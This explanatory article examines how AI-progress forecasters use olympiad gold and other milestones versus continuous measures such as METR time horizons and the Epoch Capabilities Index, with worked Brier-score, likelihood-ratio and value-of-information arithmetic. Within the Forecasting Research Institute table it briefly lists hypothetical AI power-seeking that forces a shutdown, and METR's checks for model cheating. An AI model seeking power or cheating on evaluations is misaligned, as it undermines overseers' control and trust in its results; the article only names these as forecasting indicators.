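# Benchmark milestones such as olympiad results as forecasting signals for AI progress

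## Milestones, benchmark scores and forecasting questions

In AI forecasting, a milestone is an achievement that an AI system either has or has not reached by a given date. One of the most closely watched is a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school pupils. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-level result one point short of gold. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had scored 35 points, the minimum for gold (Luong and Lockhart, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, 2025; Axios, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025). A year later, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported perfect scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top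 maths contest*.

Within weeks of the gold-level results of July 2025, informed people disagreed widely about what they meant for AI progress, though none of those cited here disputed the score. Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician at Brown University and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, told Reuters, in a report carried by GDN Online, that mathematicians were less than a year from using AI to solve open research problems. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, advised caution in a comment republished by the blogger Simon Willison, because contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem while good research takes months or years. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), an article by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argued that the five problems the models solved happened to be no harder than problems AI systems could already solve.

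The alternative to a milestone is a continuous measure, a quantity that can rise by degrees and be plotted over time. The most common is a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The same progress can often be described either way. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 40% in January and rises 5 points a month, to 85% in October. One forecaster plots all ten monthly scores. Another asks when AI will reach 80% and records only a date in September. The monthly scores show when AI reached 80% and also how it got there, which the date alone doesn't. In August, the second forecaster knows only that the score is still below 80%, which would be true at 75% or at 20%. However, the second forecaster's prediction can be clearly right or wrong.

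Alexander Wei, the researcher who announced OpenAI's olympiad result, placed it on a continuous scale based on how long problems take top humans. In the text reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, he wrote that models had moved from problems that take about 0.1 minutes, through problems of 1 and then 10 minutes, to IMO problems of about 100 minutes. On this scale, gold is one more tenfold step. The figures are rough, and Wei attached no dates to them, so they give an order of difficulty but no rate of progress.

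### How the IMO sets its medals

Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), each country sends up to six contestants, who sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper lasts four and a half hours and has three problems. Each problem earns a whole number of points up to 7, so the maximum score is 42. Contestants work alone, without books, calculators or computers. The regulations also ask for new problems that no other competition has used, so a model that finished training before the papers appeared is unlikely to have been trained on the problems. This is one reason forecasters like the contest as a test.

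Solutions are written proofs. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI explained that a correct final answer without a proof earns at most 1 point, and that markers give partial credit sparingly. Each day usually has an easy, a medium and a hard problem, in that order, so Problems 3 and 6 are usually the hardest. Most contestants score few or no points on them.

Medals have no fixed pass mark. After the marking, a Jury of national team leaders sets the minimum scores for gold, silver and bronze. Under the regulations, the Jury must give medals to no more than half of the contestants, unless two thirds of its members agree to exceed that, and must keep gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. Since 2015, Jury members have debated and voted on charts of how many medals each option would produce, without seeing the underlying scores, which makes it harder for leaders to favour their own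 teams (Myers 2026, *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*). In 2026, slightly more than half of the contestants won medals, with 55 golds, 105 silvers and 189 bronzes.

A gold-level score for an AI system therefore means a score at or above that year's human cut-off, whoever did the grading. The cut-off varies considerably, and according to the IMO's *Results*, it was 24 points in 2021, 34 in 2022 and 35 in 2025. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in 2024, which was silver-level that year but would have earned gold in 2021 and only bronze in 2022. By contrast, a score of 35 would have met the gold cut-off in every year from 1996 on.

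Raw points are not a clear replacement for medals in year-to-year comparisons, because the exam's difficulty changes, and 28 points on a hard exam may be a better performance than 34 on an easy one. The medal cut-off moves to correct for this, but it corrects for difficulty as teenagers experience it. Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" for this reason. People and AI systems find different problems hard, so gold can be easier for an AI system in a year when the problems are hard mainly for humans, and out of reach in a year when they are hard mainly for AI.

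Forecasters use other contests in the same way. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the programming counterpart of the IMO. One AI company took part on site in 2025 and two more took part remotely, according to IOI committee minutes (International Olympiad in Informatics, 2025). In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams write programs under a time limit. *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025) reported a gold-level result for a Google model that September. The Putnam is a yearly mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, which Epoch AI describes as the premier college competition.

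### From a milestone to a forecast

Forecasting a milestone requires a question precise enough to have an answer. The question's resolution criteria are the written rules for what counts as yes, no or void, and the resolver is the person or body that applies them. For example, Manifold, a site where people bet play money on the outcomes of questions, hosted the question *What will be the cutoff for gold in IMO 2026?* The criterion was the figure on the official IMO website after the contest, so Manifold, which was also the resolver, only had to look up a number. While the question was open, traders put 83% on a cut-off between 28 and 34 points, 9% on 21 to 27, 7% on 35 or more, and about 1% on anything lower. The cut-off was 29, as the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) confirms.

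"Will an AI win gold at the IMO?" is much harder to specify. Contestants must be school pupils under 20, so the Jury doesn't award medals to machines. The criteria therefore have to define an equivalent, including whose grading counts, how long the system may work and what tools it may use. They may also specify who must be able to use the system. Manifold, for example, had a separate question about gold for a *publicly available* language model. The two models that scored 35 points in July 2025 were experimental and, as Axios reported at the time, not yet open to the public, so their results could settle the general question without settling Manifold's separate one.

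Some forecasts can't be scored because they depend on a condition that is never met. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI gave a 70% chance that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for writing computer-checkable proofs in a formal language, would win gold if Google released its results. Google instead announced a result from its Gemini language model, so a resolver would have had to declare the forecast void.

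People attach probabilities to such questions in several ways. In an expert survey, a researcher asks specialists for a date or a probability and usually reports the median; the specialists lose nothing if they are wrong. A forecasting tournament puts the same questions to many people and ranks them by accuracy once the answers are known. A prediction market lets people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if the answer is yes, so a price of 83 cents on a one-dollar contract implies a probability of about 83%. Two people can also bet against each other, as the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky did in 2022 over IMO gold. The odds of a bet also imply a probability, since someone who stakes $10 on yes against another person's $90 comes out ahead on average only if the chance of yes is above 10%.

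### Scoring the forecast and weighing the result

The usual grade for a probability is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome,

Brier score = (p − o)²,

where p is the probability given to yes, and o is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. Lower is better. Take the Manifold traders' 83% on a cut-off between 28 and 34 as a yes-or-no forecast. The answer was yes, so the score is (0.83 − 1)² = 0.029. Had the cut-off fallen outside that range, the same forecast would have scored 0.83² = 0.69. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. A single score is weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster whose 83% is exactly right will still see the answer come out no about one time in six; one has to average over many questions.

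The Brier score measures how accurate a forecast was once the outcome is known, but not how far that outcome should change beliefs about something else, such as how fast AI is improving. Measuring that requires the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another.

Suppose a person wakes to a wet street and wonders whether it rained in the night. Rain always leaves the street wet. On dry nights it is wet one time in eight, because a cleaning truck has come by. The wet street is then eight times more probable if it rained than if it did not, and the likelihood ratio is 8. If the person had put the chance of rain at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, the rule for updating is to multiply:

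new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds become 8 to 4, or a chance of two in three. We can count such evidence in bits, where one bit is a likelihood ratio of 2. Since 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, the wet street provides three bits. If the truck came every night, though, the street would be wet whether or not it rained. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, or zero bits, and the person would learn nothing about the rain from the wet street.

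Much of the argument about olympiad gold is over how likely the result was even without much new progress. In *TheBayesian's Shortform*, a forecaster who posts as TheBayesian thought Google DeepMind's gold deserved little weight, because the 2025 problems were unusually easy and the company's system from the year before might well have won gold on them too. OpenAI's gold surprised the forecaster more, since by OpenAI's account it came from a general reasoning model. Both companies scored 35 points, so a question that asked only whether an AI would reach gold-level would have treated the two results as the same, although this forecaster considered them quite different as evidence.

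The ratio also depends on what a person knew beforehand. Epoch AI granted that anyone unaware that AI systems could solve easy and medium olympiad problems should change their view after the gold medal result. People who had followed earlier results had already counted most of that evidence, and counting it again would be a mistake. The ratio also depends on which two hypotheses it compares. Jung asked whether AI would soon help with research mathematics, while Epoch AI asked whether the models had gained an ability they lacked in the spring. A result can be strong evidence on one of these questions and almost none on the other, so part of their disagreement was about which question to ask.

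Forecasters divide broadly into three camps over which signals to watch. The first holds that dated milestones such as olympiad gold are good signals because they commit people in advance to an event that outsiders can check. The second prefers continuous measures because they show how fast systems are improving and how close they were to a threshold before crossing it. The third holds that both kinds of evidence come from tidy tasks with clear answers and miss the abilities that matter in messy real-world work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists this gap among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence.

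## The case for forecasting dated milestones

Olympiad gold was a target for AI researchers before it became a popular forecasting question. Daniel Selsam, then at Microsoft Research, helped found the IMO Grand Challenge, a public effort to build an AI that wins gold. He told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that olympiad problems are the hardest kind that clever people can learn to solve with some reliability. In May 2021, on a chat forum for users of Lean, software that checks proofs, he agreed with a colleague that the challenge was at heart a simple question of whether a computer could win gold and, if so, what it would take.

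Supporters of dated milestones favour questions such as whether an AI will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by a given year. The problems are new each year, so an AI company can't prepare its system for the exact paper, and it can't lower the cut-off, which is set for human contestants. The contest has a fixed date, so a forecast that names a year can be checked that year. People who can't follow the proofs still know what a gold medal is. When Google DeepMind reached 35 points in 2025, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score and called it a "much-desired milestone", in a statement that a member of the Lean community posted to a forum. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces OpenAI's announcement, which described gold as a "longstanding grand challenge in AI". Both companies were claiming success on a test that outsiders had proposed years earlier.

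The biggest attraction of dated milestones is that people can commit to a forecast years ahead, even in a field with no trend to extend. In early 2022, automated theorem proving attracted little investment, and Christiano thought there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He and Yudkowsky could still each give a probability for an olympiad gold by 2025, and Christiano could write down what he would conclude if it happened. When informed people argued in 2025 about what the gold medals meant, his answer had been public for more than three years, so he could not have fitted it to the result.

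### The bet of February 2022

Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). The two men had argued in late 2021 about whether AI would transform the world gradually, as Christiano expected, or abruptly, as Yudkowsky did. They had struggled to find near-term questions on which they disagreed, but they did disagree about whether an AI built before the contest could win olympiad gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8%. Yudkowsky put it above 16%, and Christiano later treated that as exactly 16%. Yudkowsky's estimate covered only the technical capability, because he disliked the Grand Challenge's requirement that developers release the AI publicly before the contest. The only stake Christiano named was credit as a forecaster.

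Christiano based his 8% on past problems and medal cut-offs. His actual belief was narrower than the bet. He thought machines would fail on the hardest problems, especially unusual ones that fit no standard method. But a contestant can win gold without solving those, since full marks on four of the six problems are enough in some years. Christiano also expected that ordinary programs could solve most olympiad geometry if someone tried hard enough. The easiest problems are often nearly mechanical, and the bet covered four contests, so machines had four chances at a favorable set of problems.

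A commenter who had served on the jury of another olympiad, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, argued this point using the 2015 paper. Its five easiest problems included two in geometry and two on types of equations that suit specialised programs. Such a program might have scored 35 points without anything close to the ability needed for Problem 6. Christiano agreed that 2015 would have been a good year for a machine. He had to allow for this kind of luck in his forecast, which made gold an imprecise test of what he actually believed.

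He therefore made a second prediction, giving a 4% chance that an AI would solve the single hardest problem in any of the four years. He would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing each paper, but thought it better to commit to a rule. Problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, Problem 3 would count instead.

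The rule mattered in 2024, when Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. AlphaProof solved Problem 6 by working through a long series of cases, though almost no human contestant solved it, and failed on Problem 3. A forecaster who had named Problem 6 would have had to concede or argue about the several days AlphaProof took. In 2025 the rule pointed to Problem 6, and OpenAI's model responded that it couldn't solve it, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

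Even so, the 4% was inconsistent with estimates Christiano gave in the comments. There he considered three-variable inequalities, which machines handle well. He thought there might be a 10% chance of one being the hardest problem at some point in the four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would then solve it. That route alone gives a 5% chance.

Christiano also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning roughly AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, from 25% to about 40%. His probability of a hard takeoff, an abrupt leap to far more powerful systems, would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%, because he would take gold as evidence that engineering effort and social facts determine the pace of progress more than smooth scaling does. He would also suspect that his error bars were too narrow, which would favour Yudkowsky's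 view that the future is hard to predict.

He also specified what gold would leave open. He and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems, so the result would have little bearing on deep facts about intelligence. It couldn't test trend extrapolation, because there was no trend to extrapolate. It also couldn't show whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because theorem proving had never been a crowded field. Silver or bronze, to which he gave about 20%, wouldn't change his view. Gold in only some of the years, without the hardest problems, would move him in the same direction but less far. This is close to what happened in 2025, so by his own account the medals should have left him somewhat below 40%.

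### What the two outcomes were worth

Yudkowsky gave gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so gold was worth a likelihood ratio of 2 in his favour. Christiano stood to gain much less from the opposite outcome, because both men expected it:

gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2, or 1 bit to Yudkowsky

no gold: 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.10, or about 1/8 bit to Christiano

The update on transformative AI follows the same rule, but it compares two futures instead of two people. Christiano's stated move from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. This implies that he thought gold was twice as likely in a world that would have transformative AI by 2040 as in one that would not.

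He gave no figure for what he would believe if no gold came, but his other numbers fix it. A person who expects to be more convinced after hearing the answer, averaging over both possible answers, ought to be more convinced already. So today's 25% has to equal the average of the two later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is:

0.25 = 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × x

This gives x = 0.237, so four years without gold should have lowered Christiano's estimate only from 25% to 23.7%. Counting both outcomes, the expected size of the change was 0.08 × 15 + 0.92 × 1.3, or about 2.4 percentage points. Gold would have changed his estimate a lot, but in February 2022 he could expect to learn rather little from the question.

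A milestone forecast can also inform people well before its deadline, provided that traders or forecasters keep updating it. In July 2024, when AI had reached silver level and traders on a prediction market put gold at 69%, a commenter on *AI achieves silver medal standard* (2024) suggested moving part of the way to Christiano's conclusions at once. The arithmetic supports this. Yudkowsky could by then expect to gain 0.69 × 1 − 0.31 × 0.13, or about 0.65 bits, and weighting Christiano's two figures for transformative AI by the same probabilities gives about 35%. Silver would not have changed Christiano's view if it had been the final result, but with a year left it made gold much more likely.

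### What makes a milestone informative

A milestone is worth forecasting only if its outcome is uncertain and competing hypotheses give it different probabilities. Epoch AI's forecasts for the 2025 olympiad illustrate both conditions. Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, so the outcome was uncertain, but it expected nearly all such golds to come from problems solvable by brute force, which would reveal nothing new about the system. A creative solution would have been more informative, but Epoch AI gave AlphaProof only a 5% chance of impressing in that way.

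A likelihood ratio captures how far the hypotheses disagree about an outcome but ignores how probable that outcome is. Value of information takes in both. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define it as the expected fall in uncertainty about an ultimate question once a nearer question has an answer:

VOI = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

Here p is the current probability of the ultimate event and q is the probability that the nearer question comes out yes. The probability of the ultimate event becomes p₁ after a yes and p₀ after a no. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit at 50% and falls to 0 at certainty:

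H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

Christiano's 25% forecast for transformative AI has an entropy of 0.811 bits. A gold medal would have raised his forecast to 40% and the entropy to 0.971 bits, since 40% is closer to a coin flip. No gold would have lowered the entropy to 0.790 bits. Weighted by the probabilities of gold (8%) and no gold (92%), the average is 0.804 bits. Learning the answer would therefore have reduced his initial uncertainty by about 0.007 bits, or 0.8%, on average.

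Now suppose he had given gold a 50% chance and would still have raised his estimate from 25% to 40% on seeing it. Gold would have the same likelihood ratio of 2, but no gold would lower his estimate from 25% to 10%, because he would have expected gold more. The value of information would be 0.091 bits, or 11% of his uncertainty, which is about 13 times the value under his actual forecast.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions to write subquestions with "high entropy", meaning that their answers are not almost certainly true or false.

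### Choosing questions with conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has used value of information to search for better questions about AI. The ultimate question in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) for about an hour each.

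Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction, then brainstormed events by an early date, such as 2030, that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot. After picking the best event and estimating its effect, the interviewee repeated the exercise for two later dates, each time building on the events already chosen. The chain of events, with a probability for each branch, is the conditional tree. The researchers wrote 75 precise questions from these interviews, filtered them using one-minute judgements, and asked eight superforecasters and 11 experts to forecast the remaining ones more carefully.

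McCaslin and colleagues expressed each score as a percentage of the person's starting uncertainty, because someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1% has little uncertainty to remove. The table gives the average scores for the leading questions and for three questions from forecasting sites.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the global response is ineffectual, by 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
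| AI systems bar many people from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible soon and at low cost, by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high and safety indicators are poor, by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
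| No capable AI system with good signs of alignment exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| An AI passes a demanding Turing test before 2030 (from forecasting sites) | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| A RoboCup (robot football) milestone (from forecasting sites) | 0.02% | not asked |
| A chess milestone for language models (from forecasting sites) | 0.00% | not asked |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as popular ones from the forecasting sites. The comparison was a little unfair, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, because the sites' questions weren't written to find indicators of extinction. The ranking is also sensitive to individual forecasters' answers. The second-ranked question scored 3.55%, mostly because of one superforecaster. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their probability of extinction from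 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which gives a score of 25% of the starting uncertainty. The other seven forecasters' scores averaged about 0.5%.

The evidence on olympiad gold is mixed. McCaslin and colleagues judged that, of the top five questions on the forecasting site Metaculus in July 2024, only the one about IMO gold was interesting mainly as an indicator of something more important. But they didn't score it, and the most similar milestones they did score, in chess and robot football, scored almost nothing. Christiano's figures put gold at 0.8%, around the middle of the superforecasters' list. His ultimate question was different, though, and a test of mathematical ability ought to bear more directly on when transformative AI arrives than on whether AI causes extinction.

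### A few hours of thought

Christiano originally suggested that someone who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano if an AI won gold, and Christiano 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky if none did. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought the update was far too large, since neither man seemed to have put much effort into the olympiad question, and proposed a factor of around 1.05 if Yudkowsky won.

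Christiano largely conceded. He explained that the doubling follows if someone mixes two experts' forecasts and reweights them by results. But the bet compared a few hours of his own thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people wanted to know whose model of AI was right. He moved the suggestion to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

He was right to retreat, as another comment in the same thread shows. Someone gave gold a 30% chance and, when a reader asked why, offered only an intuition that it would be easier than most people thought. Under the bet's arithmetic, this person scored 1.9 bits more than Christiano and 0.9 more than Yudkowsky, but that doesn't show that the commenter had the best theory of AI.

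A third commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%, and Christiano admitted that this sort of thing made him uneasy about the bet. If many people who didn't share Yudkowsky's views also expected gold, a gold result could count against Christiano's forecast without specifically supporting Yudkowsky's theory of abrupt change. By the time the prediction market on the bet resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement, one reader had lost track of which models had led to the disagreement.

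The objection applies less to the list of stated updates. Christiano's judgement that gold is twice as likely if transformative AI is coming by 2040 doesn't depend on who won the bet. It may be wrong, and it too is based on limited thought, but he stated it in a form others can dispute.

### Would more bets do better?

Christiano wanted more bets because updates of this size accumulate slowly. If his 8% was exactly right, he could expect to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or 0.04 bits. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.05 bits. At that rate, it would take 20 to 25 independent bets to gain an expected total of one bit. If one man gave a probability of one third and the other two thirds, the expected gain would be a third of a bit per question, so three questions would be enough.

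Yudkowsky and Christiano couldn't find such questions. Yudkowsky had named several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a doubling of the world economy within four years and a $10 trillion training run. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but he saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended, in which case Yudkowsky couldn't collect. They also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time. Long bets also tie up money. A commenter who pushed the market on the bet down from 58% to 40% thought the price was very good, but expected the stake to be stuck there for years.

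The outcomes of bets on AI also tend to be correlated, so 20 bets provide less evidence than 20 independent ones would. McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters about four of the highest-ranked events at once, covering all 16 combinations of yes and no. If all four happened, the average estimate of extinction risk would be 10.7 times as high. If none did, it would fall to 0.3 times its starting level. Individually, the same events had average multipliers of 23.2, 13.4, 2.4 and 1.9. Their product is about 1,400, which would raise the group's original average of 0.25% far above 100%. Outliers inflate the individual multipliers, but the events also provide overlapping evidence. Someone who has already seen AI kill a million people would learn less from a second warning.

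Good questions are also hard to find, even for people looking for them. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a project in which 22 people with opposed views looked together for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

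Dai and colleagues gave a similar task to eight language models, using 293 questions from a prediction market. They scored each proposed subquestion by how far the market price moved around the time the subquestion was answered. More capable models did better, but even the best only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of FRI's most informative questions to public forecasting. FRI's questions begin to resolve in 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying their participants again then to check whether people change their minds as much as they said they would.

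## The case for following continuous measures

People who prefer continuous measures want to know how far a system is from a gold-medal score and how fast that gap is shrinking, so they can estimate when the system will reach it. They also argue that milestones make progress look more sudden than it is, and a simple calculation supports this.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

In 2025, five complete solutions out of six were enough for gold. Suppose an AI system solves each problem with probability p, that success on one problem has no bearing on the others, and that there is no partial credit. The system wins gold if it solves all six problems, or if it solves exactly five, which can happen in six ways:

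chance of gold = 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

| Chance of solving each problem | Chance of gold |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 60% | 23% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 80% | 66% |
| 90% | 89% |

Raising a model's chance of solving each problem from 30% to 50% is a large improvement in mathematics, but it raises the chance of gold only from 1% to 11%. An increase from 60% to 80% raises the chance of gold from 23% to 66%. The chance of gold rises fastest when the chance of solving each problem is 80%, where each extra percentage point adds about 2.5 points to the chance of gold.

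The year of the first gold also depends partly on luck. Suppose p starts at 50% and rises by 10 percentage points a year. The probability that the first gold comes in the first year is 11%, followed by 21% for the second, 29% for the third, 26% for the fourth and 12% for the fifth. Even a forecaster who knew the rate of improvement perfectly couldn't name the right year with more than 29% confidence. An early gold would look like a breakthrough and a late one like a stall, although the system improved at the same pace in both cases.

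A six-problem exam also gives a poor estimate of p. If the true value is 70%, the share of problems solved will typically be off by about 19 percentage points. On a benchmark of 300 similar problems, the typical error would be under 3 points.

The calculation assumes that all six problems are equally hard for the system, which was not true in 2025. A system that always solves the same five problems and never solves the sixth averages 83% and wins gold every time, while a system with an 83% chance on each problem has the same average but wins gold only 74% of the time. So the average score isn't enough to predict a medal, and a forecaster also needs to know which problems the system solves.

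### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have had a version of this argument about language models in general. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called abilities emergent if they are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. By their definition, nobody can predict such an ability just by extrapolating from smaller models' performance. If many important abilities are like this, following a curve gives little warning of them.

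Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that sudden jumps in measured ability often come from the scoring. If a sum has a five-digit answer and earns credit only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3%. At 90% per digit, it will score 59%. Steady improvement per digit can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. When they rescored arithmetic answers with a measure that gave credit for being nearly right, much of the apparent jump disappeared. They also made image models appear to have emergent abilities by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

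Later work supports only part of this. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), continuous scores smooth out some of the jumps, but others remain. For example, when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, some runs acquire an ability and others don't, with few in between. The average over many runs can hide this split by rising gradually. The survey also covers evidence that models sometimes reorganise their internal workings as they acquire an ability, which a change of scoring rule can't explain.

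A jump in scores can matter even when the scoring method creates it. One wrong step invalidates a proof, so a person who needs correct proofs gets little from a model that is right about most of the steps. A smooth measure helps this person only if someone can convert it into the chance of a complete proof. The formula for gold does this for an imaginary contest, but nobody has such a formula for most abilities.

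Perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed for comparing AI developers, illustrates the problem. It measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Developers can track it throughout the first and longest phase of training. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the proposal but noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar values, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and from models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI won its olympiad gold during those years, and someone who followed only perplexity would have had almost no warning of it. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity values.

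### How METR measures a time horizon

A forecaster therefore needs a measure closer to the work in question. The best known is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, and it stands in for difficulty. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

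METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR uses self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a program can check. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. If one person took one hour and another took four, the length would be two hours. METR uses estimates for tasks where it has no reliable times.

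METR then runs the AI model six times on each task, looks for cheating, and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that links the length of a task to the model's chance of success. In terms of odds, the curve is:

odds of success = (h / t)ᵝ

Here t is the length of the task, and METR chooses h and β to fit the model's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1 to 1, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model's odds of success are 4 to 1 (80%) on half-hour tasks and 1 to 4 (20%) on eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour.

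The curve describes an average, and results on individual tasks can be far from it. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Every new model gives forecasters another data point, whether or not it reaches a recognised milestone. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's horizon estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. They concluded that, if the results carry over to real software work, AI would be able to do many month-long tasks within five years.

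### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Most benchmarks cover only a short stretch of progress, because early models fail nearly everything and later ones get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many of them into one scale. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and the main idea is to estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together:

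expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose s is 1 for two benchmarks. Model A scores 50% on the easy one and has not taken the hard one. Model B scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Model C has taken only the hard one and scores 50%. A score of 50% means that a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. B's 73% puts it one unit above the easy benchmark, and therefore one unit above A. Its 27% puts it one unit below the hard benchmark, and therefore one unit below C. C is therefore two units above A, although they have no test in common. Real scores never fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that come closest to reproducing all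 of them.

Such an index can continue as old benchmarks become too easy, if some models are tested on both old and new ones. It can also show a change of pace, which is hard to see from a list of milestones because nobody knows how far apart they are in capability. In November 2026, METR reported that scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR took this to mean that Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one.

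Epoch AI also found that progress had sped up on three of the measures it examined. All three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers and where companies have concentrated their training, so the speed-up may not extend to other work.

### From a trend to a date

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, a forecaster can calculate when it will reach any chosen length:

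days to wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. A threshold of one working month, or about 167 hours, is 13.9 times as long, which is 3.8 doublings. How long those doublings would take depends on which trend line is used. In the January update of its estimates, METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled every 196 days if the trend line starts in 2019, every 131 days if it starts in 2023, and every 89 days if it starts in 2024.

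The starting point is uncertain too, since METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The table gives the month a model would first reach the threshold under each combination.

| Doubling time | Starting from 5 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | May 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |
| 131 days | November 2027 | June 2027 | July 2026 |
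| 196 days | October 2028 | February 2028 | October 2026 |

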